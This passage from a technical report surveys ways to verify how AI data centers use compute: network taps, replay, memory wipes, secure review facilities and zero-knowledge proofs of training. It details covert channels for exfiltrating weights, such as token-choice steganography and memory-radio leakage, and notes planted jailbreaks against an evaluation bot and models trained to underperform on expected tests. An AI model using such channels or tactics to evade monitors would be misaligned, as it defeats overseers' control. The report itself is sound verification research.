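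The operator must store everything it may later have to hand over. A site with 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second would send out about 1,260 petabytes a year if every token traveled in its own 200-byte message. Hard drives for this much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of the data center. Sending several tokens per message or compressing the data would greatly reduce the storage needed.

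### What can still get out

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between nearly tied tokens | 40 megabits per second for 200,000 GPUs | Exactly reproducible outputs |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high, but not estimated | A fixed order |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 1.9 kilobits per second on a fast link | A fixed number per connection |
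| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day | Investigation of unusual failure rates |

The first figure assumes that replay tolerates rounding differences, which lets the operator hide about 0.1 bits of a message in each token. At 40 megabits per second, the operator could send out a 1 TB model in 2.3 days. But the site reaches this rate only if every chip is generating declared answers, which leaves no chips for hidden work. An operator who diverted half the chips could still send out the model at 20 megabits per second, in under five days. At that rate, the 33 MB of rollouts that accounted for most of the gains in Sheng and colleagues' experiment would take 13 seconds.

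Exact replay would close most of this channel. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, last updated April 2026) estimates that strict rules could limit hidden messages through the boundary to roughly 100 bits per second. At that rate, transferring the 33 MB would take a month. Cankaya calls his figures informed guesses at best, because he had no data on the traffic crossing the boundary of a real AI data center.

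The gateway does little to restrict hidden messages entering the site, because users can write anything in their prompts and may upload images or video. An operator with a secret training site could use such messages to send new weights to the monitored chips. Getting the rollouts back out would be harder, since answers from a secret model should fail the replay. Suppose half of the 200,000 GPUs generated secret rollouts and the operator hid them in the other half's answers. At four bytes per token, only about 0.3% of the rollouts would fit.

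All of this assumes that no data bypasses the gateway. Researchers have sent data from an isolated computer by using its memory as a radio transmitter, at about 1,000 bits per second across three meters. At that rate, sending a 1 TB model would take more than 250 years, but sending 33 MB would take three days. In his working paper, Cankaya identifies radio signals and power lines as the fastest of these physical channels. He thinks jamming and filters could realistically keep them below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them.

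### Taps at the boundary and between servers

Boundary taps are cheap because an AI data center exchanges little data with the outside world. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100s or H200s generate 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, including formatting, this is 96 MB per second. At the same rate, a site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second. To be safe, he plans for 100 times that much, which would take about 150 reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) and 300 optical transceivers. They would cost $885,000, or just under 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost. The estimate leaves out guards, cameras and other physical security, without which an operator could run a cable around the tap.

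Taps between servers could detect the hidden work itself, not just its results, but they have to deal with far more data.

| Place | What the verifier can observe | Parts, as a share of data-center cost |
|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | Prompts, answers, files and commands | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Models and datasets loaded, checkpoints saved | 0.3–0.5%, or about 0.6–0.8% with new transceivers |
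| Optical links between chips | Samples of gradients and activations | 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links within a rack | Exchanges between chips that share a model | No estimate; needs help from the manufacturer |

An appendix to Cankaya's note gives 0.6–0.75% for storage even without new transceivers, but the parts it lists add up to the lower range in the table.

A group of 256 GPUs can exchange over 200 terabits per second with other groups, which is too much to record. Cankaya would put a splitter on every optical link and use an optical switch to connect one link at a time to the recording equipment. The links would be picked at random, so the operator couldn't predict which one would be recorded next. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per group. A single captured gradient contains so many numbers that it is effectively unique, so the verifier can repeat the declared training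 step and check whether it produces the same gradient.

But splitters divert some of the light, typically 5–10%, and many links have little to spare. Measurements from Meta's data centers suggest that even a small loss would make links fail noticeably more often. Splitters also don't work on copper, which connects more and more chips within a rack. Cankaya warns that a coming Nvidia rack with 576 linked chips could train a frontier model without sending gradients over any optical link. Whether it could depends on the size of the run. To finish 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, each chip would have to be about 50 times as fast as an H100, but for 10^25 FLOP, five times would be enough. A Google pod can hold more than 9,000 chips, so splitters between pods could miss an entire frontier run.

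### Filling the memory to empty it

An operator could also keep a secret model inside the perimeter and train it a little at a time between declared jobs. To prevent this, the verifier can fill all the memory with random data, which can't be compressed. If a rack with 20 TB of memory must hold 20 TB of this data, it has no room for the secret model's weights. The verifier then checks the data with timed requests, much as Monfared and colleagues did with part of one GPU's memory. After this memory wipe, the operator may load only approved models.

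A wipe erases anything the operator wanted to carry over from earlier work. Hidden work can still run afterward, but it has to start from approved files and finish before the next wipe.

The timing matters because a rack could move the random data to another machine and fetch it when asked. According to Cankaya's working paper, reading data from a server's own main memory takes about 70–200 nanoseconds, while fetching it from another server takes 1,000–2,000. A well-designed probe should be able to detect the difference, but he knows of no demonstration of this between servers. The verifier could also disconnect the rack from other machines during the wipe.

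Amodo Design, an engineering company, tested wiping a machine's memory by filling it with random-looking data that the machine computes itself. It estimated that wiping a whole rack would take about 24 hours, mostly because of the solid-state drives. These drives also have spare memory that ordinary software can't reach, and by one reading of the results, about 110 TB per rack would remain unwiped. The weights and optimizer data of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 12 TB, so the operator could hide nine such models there.

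Moving the drives out of the racks would avoid both problems and cut the time for each wipe to about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would then take up 3% of the rack's working time, compared with 14% for a weekly wipe with the drives in place.

### How the parts fit together

In a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, Cankaya combines taps, optional memory challenges and replay in one system. For inference, each group of a few hundred chips can have its own perimeter. The chips exchange large amounts of data inside it, while prompts, answers, files and commands cross the tapped link. Training needs a perimeter around the whole cluster, or extra taps for gradients and checkpoints.

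When the verifier challenges a hash, the matching data goes to a secure facility inside the data center. At least three sets of machines, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, rebuild the files, rerun the job and compare their results. An operator who can't produce data that matches the hash fails the check. If the rerun gives a different result from the original job, the two sides have to investigate. They also investigate if the sets of machines disagree, and no result leaves the facility in the meantime.

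Taps and replay alone don't rule out that the chips had time for hidden work, so Cankaya adds a form of compute accounting he calls resource accounting. Exact replay could help by confirming how many requests each chip processed at once, and so how busy it was. He says others are developing the accounting method but have not yet published it.

The operator also has to explain outgoing traffic other than answers, such as remote logins and error reports. Nobody can recompute a chip's exact temperature or a precise time stamp, so the rules would have to limit how much of this data may leave. Cankaya doesn't know how much of a real site's traffic the verifier could reproduce. A reader objected that a state could build data centers unknown to the verifier. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but treated it as outside the scope of his design.

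### The plan in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts of AI progress, proposes similar measures in "AI 2040: Plan A". To restrict chips to inference, the plan would remove the network that carries gradients between racks and limit the data rate of the remaining network. Memory wipes, taps and replay would add protection. At the optimistic end of its range, the group thinks only 0.1% of the world's AI computing power might escape monitoring. In that case, slowing training on the monitored chips a thousandfold would be enough, because beyond that point the unmonitored chips would be the greater concern.

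Critics have questioned in print whether a data limit can slow training that much. At 10 MB per second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send the gradients of a trillion-parameter model once, at one byte per parameter. But the developers of Covenant-72B exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them to 1/146 of their size at four bytes per parameter. If this worked for a trillion parameters and each step took ten seconds, a rack would compute for five minutes and then send data for 46 minutes. Training would be about ten times slower, rather than a thousand times. However, Covenant-72B was trained using only about 20 copies of the model, and a frontier data center would need thousands.

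Memory wipes would make undeclared training much harder. Reloading 12 TB of weights and optimizer data after a wipe would take two weeks at 10 MB per second, so an operator facing daily wipes could never resume the run where it stopped. A critic of one plan that includes wipes asked why the contents of memory matter if the verifier checks every output. A contributor to the plan replied that wipes are a backup in case hidden results get past the other checks.

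Another objection is that replay shows only that a program turned certain inputs into certain outputs, which a training program can also do. The contributor answered that the plan would allow only approved code and weights, so inspectors could check each program against a list. A related idea is to require that each output be reproducible from approved files, a small input and a limited amount of computation. A million tokens of input take up about 2 MB, whereas one training step for a trillion-parameter model needs the 12 TB left by the previous step, about six million times as much. This requirement would therefore catch training even if the operator split it into many small jobs.

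The contributor conceded that incoming video could hide new weights under this plan too, and that replay on machines the verifier trusts could expose customer data and trade secrets.

### What exists so far

| Component | State | Evidence or main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Complete gateway | Design | A software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, but 100,000 GPUs would need about 320,000 |
| Taps that record traffic | Commercial products | The German stock exchange uses 60, but none is designed for two states that distrust each other |
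| Active warden | Working prototype | Researchers reprogrammed a network switch, which users have to trust |
| Random sampling between racks | Design | Amodo Design is studying whether the links can spare the light |
| Memory wipe | Bench test | About a day per rack, with some memory left unwiped |
| Timed memory challenges between servers | Design | No demonstration |
| Exact replay | Software prototype | Full match for a model with 4 billion parameters on one GPU type |
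| Secure facility with three sets of machines | Design | Builds on simpler systems from nuclear arms control |
| Resource accounting | Unpublished work | No public results |
| Whole system, including the AI 2040 version | Design | No demonstration |

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. One inference server, one gateway and one verification server would be enough, because a larger site would use more of the same parts. The demonstration would show whether the hardware works, but not whether guards and sensors could keep a state from bypassing the gateway.

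The field is small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop with about 40 participants and says that technical demonstrations are still at an early stage, held back by a lack of staff, money and coordination.

If states deployed these systems worldwide, Cankaya would have them start with boundary taps, add storage taps within about a year and phase in the sampling of traffic between chips over several years. The supply of optical switches for sampling is a likely bottleneck. His estimate of about 390,000 switches fits the 100 million H100-equivalents expected by 2027, not the current stock of 15 million that he says he used. The current stock would need about 59,000, nearly six times the roughly 10,000 that manufacturers made in 2023.

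## Can all this be done without revealing weights or data?

A verifier who reruns a model's answers or a piece of its training needs the weights and often the data, which no company wants to give to a regulator, let alone to a rival state. Operators could protect these secrets in two ways. Machines in a guarded facility could run the checks and release only an agreed answer. This needs no new mathematics, but both sides have to trust the building and at least some of the machines. Alternatively, the operator could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. This keeps the secrets on the operator's own machines, but proving a fine-tuning step on a large language model takes roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. A proposal from June 2026 would avoid most of this extra computation by proving only random samples of a run, though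 nobody has yet demonstrated its most difficult part.

### What an operator wants to keep secret

The weights are the most important secret, because anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. The training data can show which suppliers a company uses, and may contain personal information or text that the company had no right to copy. The code and architecture would help a competitor train an equally good model for less money. Contracts and privacy laws protect customers' prompts and answers, and a government will not want a rival to read what its officials asked.

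Readings of power, current and memory don't directly contain weights or data, but they can still reveal some information about them. Tang and colleagues could usually tell from a minute of telemetry which of 26 neural networks a chip was training. Their method picks from a known list and can't recover an unknown design. Security researchers have recovered more in other settings. In 2019 Batina and colleagues worked out the layers and weights of small networks from the electromagnetic field around a simple processor. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues reconstructed parts of chatbots' encrypted answers from the sizes of the data packets, which showed how long each token was. Neither result applies directly to readings of electrical current from a GPU that processes many requests at once, but an operator would still have good reason to limit which readings leave the building.

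The risk of revealing weights or data grows with the detail of the measurements. Nine four-byte readings per second come to about 3 MB per chip per day, while a current probe that takes 10 million two-byte samples per second collects about 1.7 TB. The verifier rarely needs all of that. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked well with 38,000 samples per second. If it ran inside the building and reported only yes or no every five seconds, about 2 KB per chip would leave each day. The operator could route this output through its own equipment to make sure it contained nothing else. The output would still reveal when a company trains and for how long, which a verifier enforcing a rule on training needs to know but competitors do not.

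### A facility that releases only the answer

Checks that need the weights or data themselves could take place in a guarded facility, such as Shavit's isolated cluster or the secure facility in Cankaya's design. When the verifier challenges a recorded answer, the machines there rerun the model on the operator's files and display only "match" or "no match". Afterward, the staff wipe the machines or destroy their drives.

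The operator has to trust that nothing else leaves, which depends on guards, searches and shielding against radio signals as much as on software. The verifier has to trust that the machines run the agreed program, but it doesn't have to trust the operator's files, because altered files would not match the hashes it already has.

In Cankaya's design, a result is released only if three sets of machines all produce it. Each side trusts one of the sets, so neither has to rely on the other's computers. If the verifier programmed its machines to hide part of the weights in their answer, or the operator programmed its machines to report a false match, the results would differ and none would be released.

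If all the machines must agree, either side could block an unwelcome result by making its own machines fail. Letting two of the three sets decide would prevent this, but then any two parties could work together to smuggle data out. It seems safer to use the majority only to decide whose machines to inspect, and to require full agreement before anything leaves.

The sets of machines should also use chips from different manufacturers, so that one hidden flaw couldn't compromise every set. But different chips round numbers differently, so even uncompromised machines might get different results. The emulator developed for exact replay could solve this problem, though it would slow the computation.

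The two sides also need to agree on the questions, because even a few bits can reveal a secret. A single bit is enough to reveal whether the training data include a certain newspaper's archive, and 256 well-chosen questions could extract a 256-bit encryption key. The 3,200 checks in the earlier example release at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is far too little to reveal the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, since those take up 800 GB.

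Some questions have no simple test, such as whether a dataset teaches dangerous biology or whether a program has a hidden purpose. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system, which they call an "Evaluations Bot", could study the sensitive material and release only a harmless conclusion. They thought this might be feasible within one to four years, but warned that a model capable enough for the work may not be trustworthy and would have to resist jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its instructions). Jailbreaks are a serious problem here because the operator supplies the material and could plant instructions to the bot in a code comment or a training document. Scher and Thiergart call this "zero-knowledge" work, but the bot sees all the material and gives no proof that its conclusion is right.

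### Turning a training step into equations

An operator produces a true zero-knowledge proof by running a calculation on its own secrets. An honest operator can always produce one, a false statement has a negligible chance of passing, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

To see how this works for training, take a model with a single weight w that predicts w × x. The operator starts with w = 2 and trains on one example, x = 3 with the correct answer 9, at a learning rate of 0.1. If the loss is half the squared error, the training step consists of four equations:

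- prediction: p = w × x = 6
- error: e = p − 9 = −3
- gradient: g = e × x = −9
- new weight: w′ = w − 0.1 × g = 2.9

The operator commits to the old weight, the example, the new weight and the three values in between. The verifier knows the form of the equations and the learning rate, but none of the committed numbers. Let d₁ to d₄ be the differences between the two sides of each equation, which are all zero if the step is correct. The verifier picks a random number r, and the operator has to prove that

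d₁ + r × d₂ + r² × d₃ + r³ × d₄ = 0

If the operator had committed to a new weight of 5 instead of 2.9, d₄ would be 2.1 and the sum would be 2.1 × r³, which is zero only if r is zero. Whatever the errors are, at most three values of r can make the sum zero. Proof systems often choose r from around 2²⁵⁵ possible values, so a cheater has practically no chance of passing. The operator can't adjust its numbers after seeing r, because it has already committed to them. Additional random numbers mask whatever the operator reveals during the check.

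The next step has to start from the commitment to 2.9, so the operator can't swap in another weight between steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) links steps in this way and then combines the proofs in pairs. Each combined proof shows that the two proofs it combines were valid. Fourteen rounds of pairing reduce 10,000 step proofs to one, and the verifier checks only that one.

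The operator commits to the dataset with a Merkle tree. It hashes every example, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. It can later show that an example belongs to the dataset by supplying one hash from each level, which takes 18 hashes for 200,000 examples. It can also prove this in zero knowledge, without revealing which example it used.

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so the operator has to round. It might store the weight in tenths, as 29 instead of 2.9. A second step on the same example gives 2.99, which the operator has to round to 30 tenths. GPUs use floating-point numbers and round differently, so most proofs describe a whole-number version of the training rather than the calculation a GPU would normally do. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, the simplified arithmetic raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 2–3%.

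These proofs also hide less than their name suggests. In the example, the verifier knew the learning rate and all the equations. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training reveal the training process, which is often a trade secret, because the public part of the proof essentially contains it.

### What the proofs cost

*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Kaizen, a system that followed in 2024, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, according to the paper *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

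Akgül and colleagues restricted their proofs to LoRA and report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for ranks 8 and 16. At rank 8, one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take 3,125 steps and about 15 hours of proving, if the reported time applies to a whole batch. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of what makes such proofs computationally demanding, lists the size of the underlying model as not reported, which makes the result hard to judge. Xia, Xu and Wang ran a different system, VeriLoRA, on one A100 with 80 GB of memory, and it needed 253 seconds per step for a model with 7 billion parameters.

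| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, as reported by Liang and colleagues | One full training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step, 2,048 tokens | Not reported | 17 seconds (rank 8) | 4–6 MB for the whole run | Under 0.2 seconds for the whole run |
| VeriLoRA, measured by Xia and colleagues | One LoRA step, 2,048 tokens | 7 billion | 253 seconds | Not reported | 40 seconds |
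| VeriLoRA, measured by Xia and colleagues | One LoRA step, 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 327 seconds | Not reported | 47 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | 17–20 MB | Under 0.5 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Not reported | Under 0.5 seconds |

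A run of 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million has about 940,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving these steps one after another would take 26 years, even for its tiny model. With VeriLoRA, each batch would contain about 7,800 pieces of 2,048 tokens, so proving one step would take one GPU 23 days. Proving the whole run would take about 59,000 GPU-years, for a model with only 7 billion parameters and most of its weights fixed. Operators could spread this work over many GPUs, but the proof would need far more GPUs than the training.

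VeriLoRA's developers put its slowdown at about 1,000-fold. Xia and colleagues measured 11,100-fold, which implies an ordinary step of 23 milliseconds. An A100 at peak speed would need about 180 milliseconds for a LoRA step of this size, so their comparison probably covered only part of the step. If the full step takes at least 180 milliseconds, the slowdown would be at most 1,400-fold, close to the developers' figure.

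Xia and colleagues found no single reason that proofs take so much time and memory. Proofs use whole numbers of up to about 256 bits, while AI chips are fast mainly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on the 7-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, which is possible only because it handles one layer at a time. The part of the proof for the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds for both 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the part for intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds. An operator could therefore save some time by proving more tokens at once, if they fit in memory. The step for the 13-billion-parameter model didn't fit on a GPU with 40 GB.

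Special chips may not solve this soon. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 accelerator designs, and only three came with tests on neural networks, all of them networks of a type used mainly for images. A change of number format might help more. One company claims in a blog post that it can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100, using a proof system that works directly with 8-bit whole numbers. That figure has not been peer reviewed, and it is for inference, so it doesn't show whether developers could train a model in such a format without making it worse.

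### Proving the result instead of the training

Liang and colleagues prove a property of the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training steps. The verifier chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a certain kind of text. The verifier chooses the test texts only after the operator has committed to the weights. The operator then runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed score. This takes the same amount of computation whether the training had a thousand steps or a million.

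The order prevents the operator from adapting the model to those texts. The same method can compare a model with an earlier version, test whether it refuses dangerous requests, or measure whether it has memorized a document. The verifier doesn't see the weights but has to know the architecture. The reported times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data of the right dimensions. Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof of a real model.

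A score doesn't show which data the operator used, how much computation the training took, or whether the operator trained the model at all rather than stealing it. A proof of the score is therefore nearly useless for checking a limit on training compute. It suits a rule about what a model can do, and could sometimes provide a clue about its training. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An unexpectedly low loss might lead a verifier to ask about undeclared training on biology. But an operator who knew what kind of test to expect could train the model to do badly on it before committing to the weights.

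The commitment also has to match the model in use. An operator could prove that one model refuses dangerous requests and serve customers a different one, unless the verifier checks that the answers customers receive come from the committed weights.

### Sampled proofs and network traffic

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed in June 2026 to prove samples of the training itself:

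1. Before training, the operator publishes one hash that covers the starting weights, the dataset and a private description of a training step. The description includes the architecture, the number formats and the order of additions.
2. The verifier picks random examples from the dataset, and the operator proves that it carried out one training step on them as described.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. Taps or specially secured network cards hash the traffic between servers.
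4. Once this record is final, the verifier reveals a random number that determines which steps, layers and values it will check. It committed to this number before the training began, so neither side could influence the selection later.
5. The operator repeats the chosen steps on its own GPUs and proves that the selected values follow from the committed ones. Where servers exchanged these values, they must also match the recorded traffic.

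The description of the training step stays private, which removes a weakness of earlier proofs. The verifier could still infer the number of layers and the approximate size of the model. The proofs also cover the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic by expressing its rounding rules as equations, about 90 for each multiplication and addition.

Sampling makes that practical. One matrix multiplication in a layer of Llama 3.1 405B can produce 33 million numbers. The operator would prove that a sample of 4,605 of them is correct. If 1% of the 33 million were wrong, the chance that the sample included none of the wrong ones would be 0.99^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰.

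Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of this comes from making the training exactly repeatable, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. They calculate that proving every layer of one step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000, and that a mixture of large and small checks would cost about $326,000 for the whole run.

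That budget covers complete proofs of only 10 steps out of 100,000, along with thousands of smaller checks. In the paper's security analysis, the verifier samples 1,000 steps. If 1% of all steps were false, it would have about a 0.004% chance of missing them all. But 1,000 complete proofs would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget, and a single false step would still go undetected 99% of the time. An operator needs only one false step to join the beginning of a permitted run to the end of a forbidden one. The estimate of $14,000 per proof also assumes 2,048 tokens per step. With 16 million tokens per step, the verifier would have to sample within each step as well, or pay thousands of times as much.

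Checking only the total computation would be much cheaper, at an estimated $15,000 to $25,000. A model with larger layers than declared would not fit the committed weights. Extra steps would show up as extra exchanges in the network record. If an operator trained on twice the declared data, half the batches would come from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of exposing this. These checks depend on having reliable taps on every link between servers.

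The title says that such verification is possible, but the paper also lists 13 unsolved problems. Three are critical:

- **Proof of the backward pass.** Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in a GPU's own number format. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a target of only a million parameters, but consider this the riskiest part of their plan. If it failed, they would have to redesign the protocol.
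- **Repeatable attention.** Making the backward pass of attention exactly repeatable slows this part of the calculation by 23–82%. They want to get this below 5%.
- **Matching traffic to calculations.** The software that moves data between GPUs may split and combine numbers differently depending on its settings. A verifier needs a fixed rule that links the bytes on a cable to the values in the calculation.

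The taps also can't observe traffic between GPUs in the same server. A run of 10 million GPU-hours might have 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, each of which could look like cheating. Storage could also be a problem, because a copy of the weights takes up 810 GB, so keeping one for each of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The alternative is to store fewer copies and repeat the training between them exactly.

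The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models or training across several data centers, so it wouldn't fit many of today's frontier runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working proof of concept could be ready in about three years, compared with six to ten for specially designed verification chips. Three years seems optimistic, because the backward pass hasn't been demonstrated yet.

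### What a proof cannot show by itself

A commitment to a dataset fixes its contents but doesn't reveal them. In Akgül and colleagues' system, the operator can prove that it used no more than a permitted number of medical texts, but the count relies on the texts' labels, so the proof would still be valid if the operator labeled a medical text as general. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on samples of the data inside the proof. This doesn't rely on the operator's labels, but the operator could run the same classifier on its data in advance and rewrite any text that was flagged.

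Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, studied computations whose correctness depends on an outside source, such as human judgment, an experiment or the web. They showed, in a standard idealized model, that not all such computations can have zero-knowledge proofs, even if the prover and verifier can compute for much longer than the original computation takes. But such proofs become possible if the source signs its answers. Publishers could likewise sign their texts, so that an operator could prove its dataset contained only signed texts without revealing which ones. The verifier would still have to trust the publishers, and a signature would show where a text came from but not whether it was safe to train on.

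A proof can also be valid and still mislead. Xia and colleagues cite work showing that an operator can choose the weights of a large model so that it does no more than a much smaller one. A proof that the large model ran would be correct, but the customer would be getting the small one. The software that checks proofs can also have gaps. In the version of one inference system that Xia and colleagues modified, a proof still passed after someone changed the weights, because the code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim.

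Finally, a proof about one run, like a check that repeats part of the training, covers only that run. An operator could prove every step of a harmless run while training a secret model on other chips, and only evidence about all the chips could rule that out.
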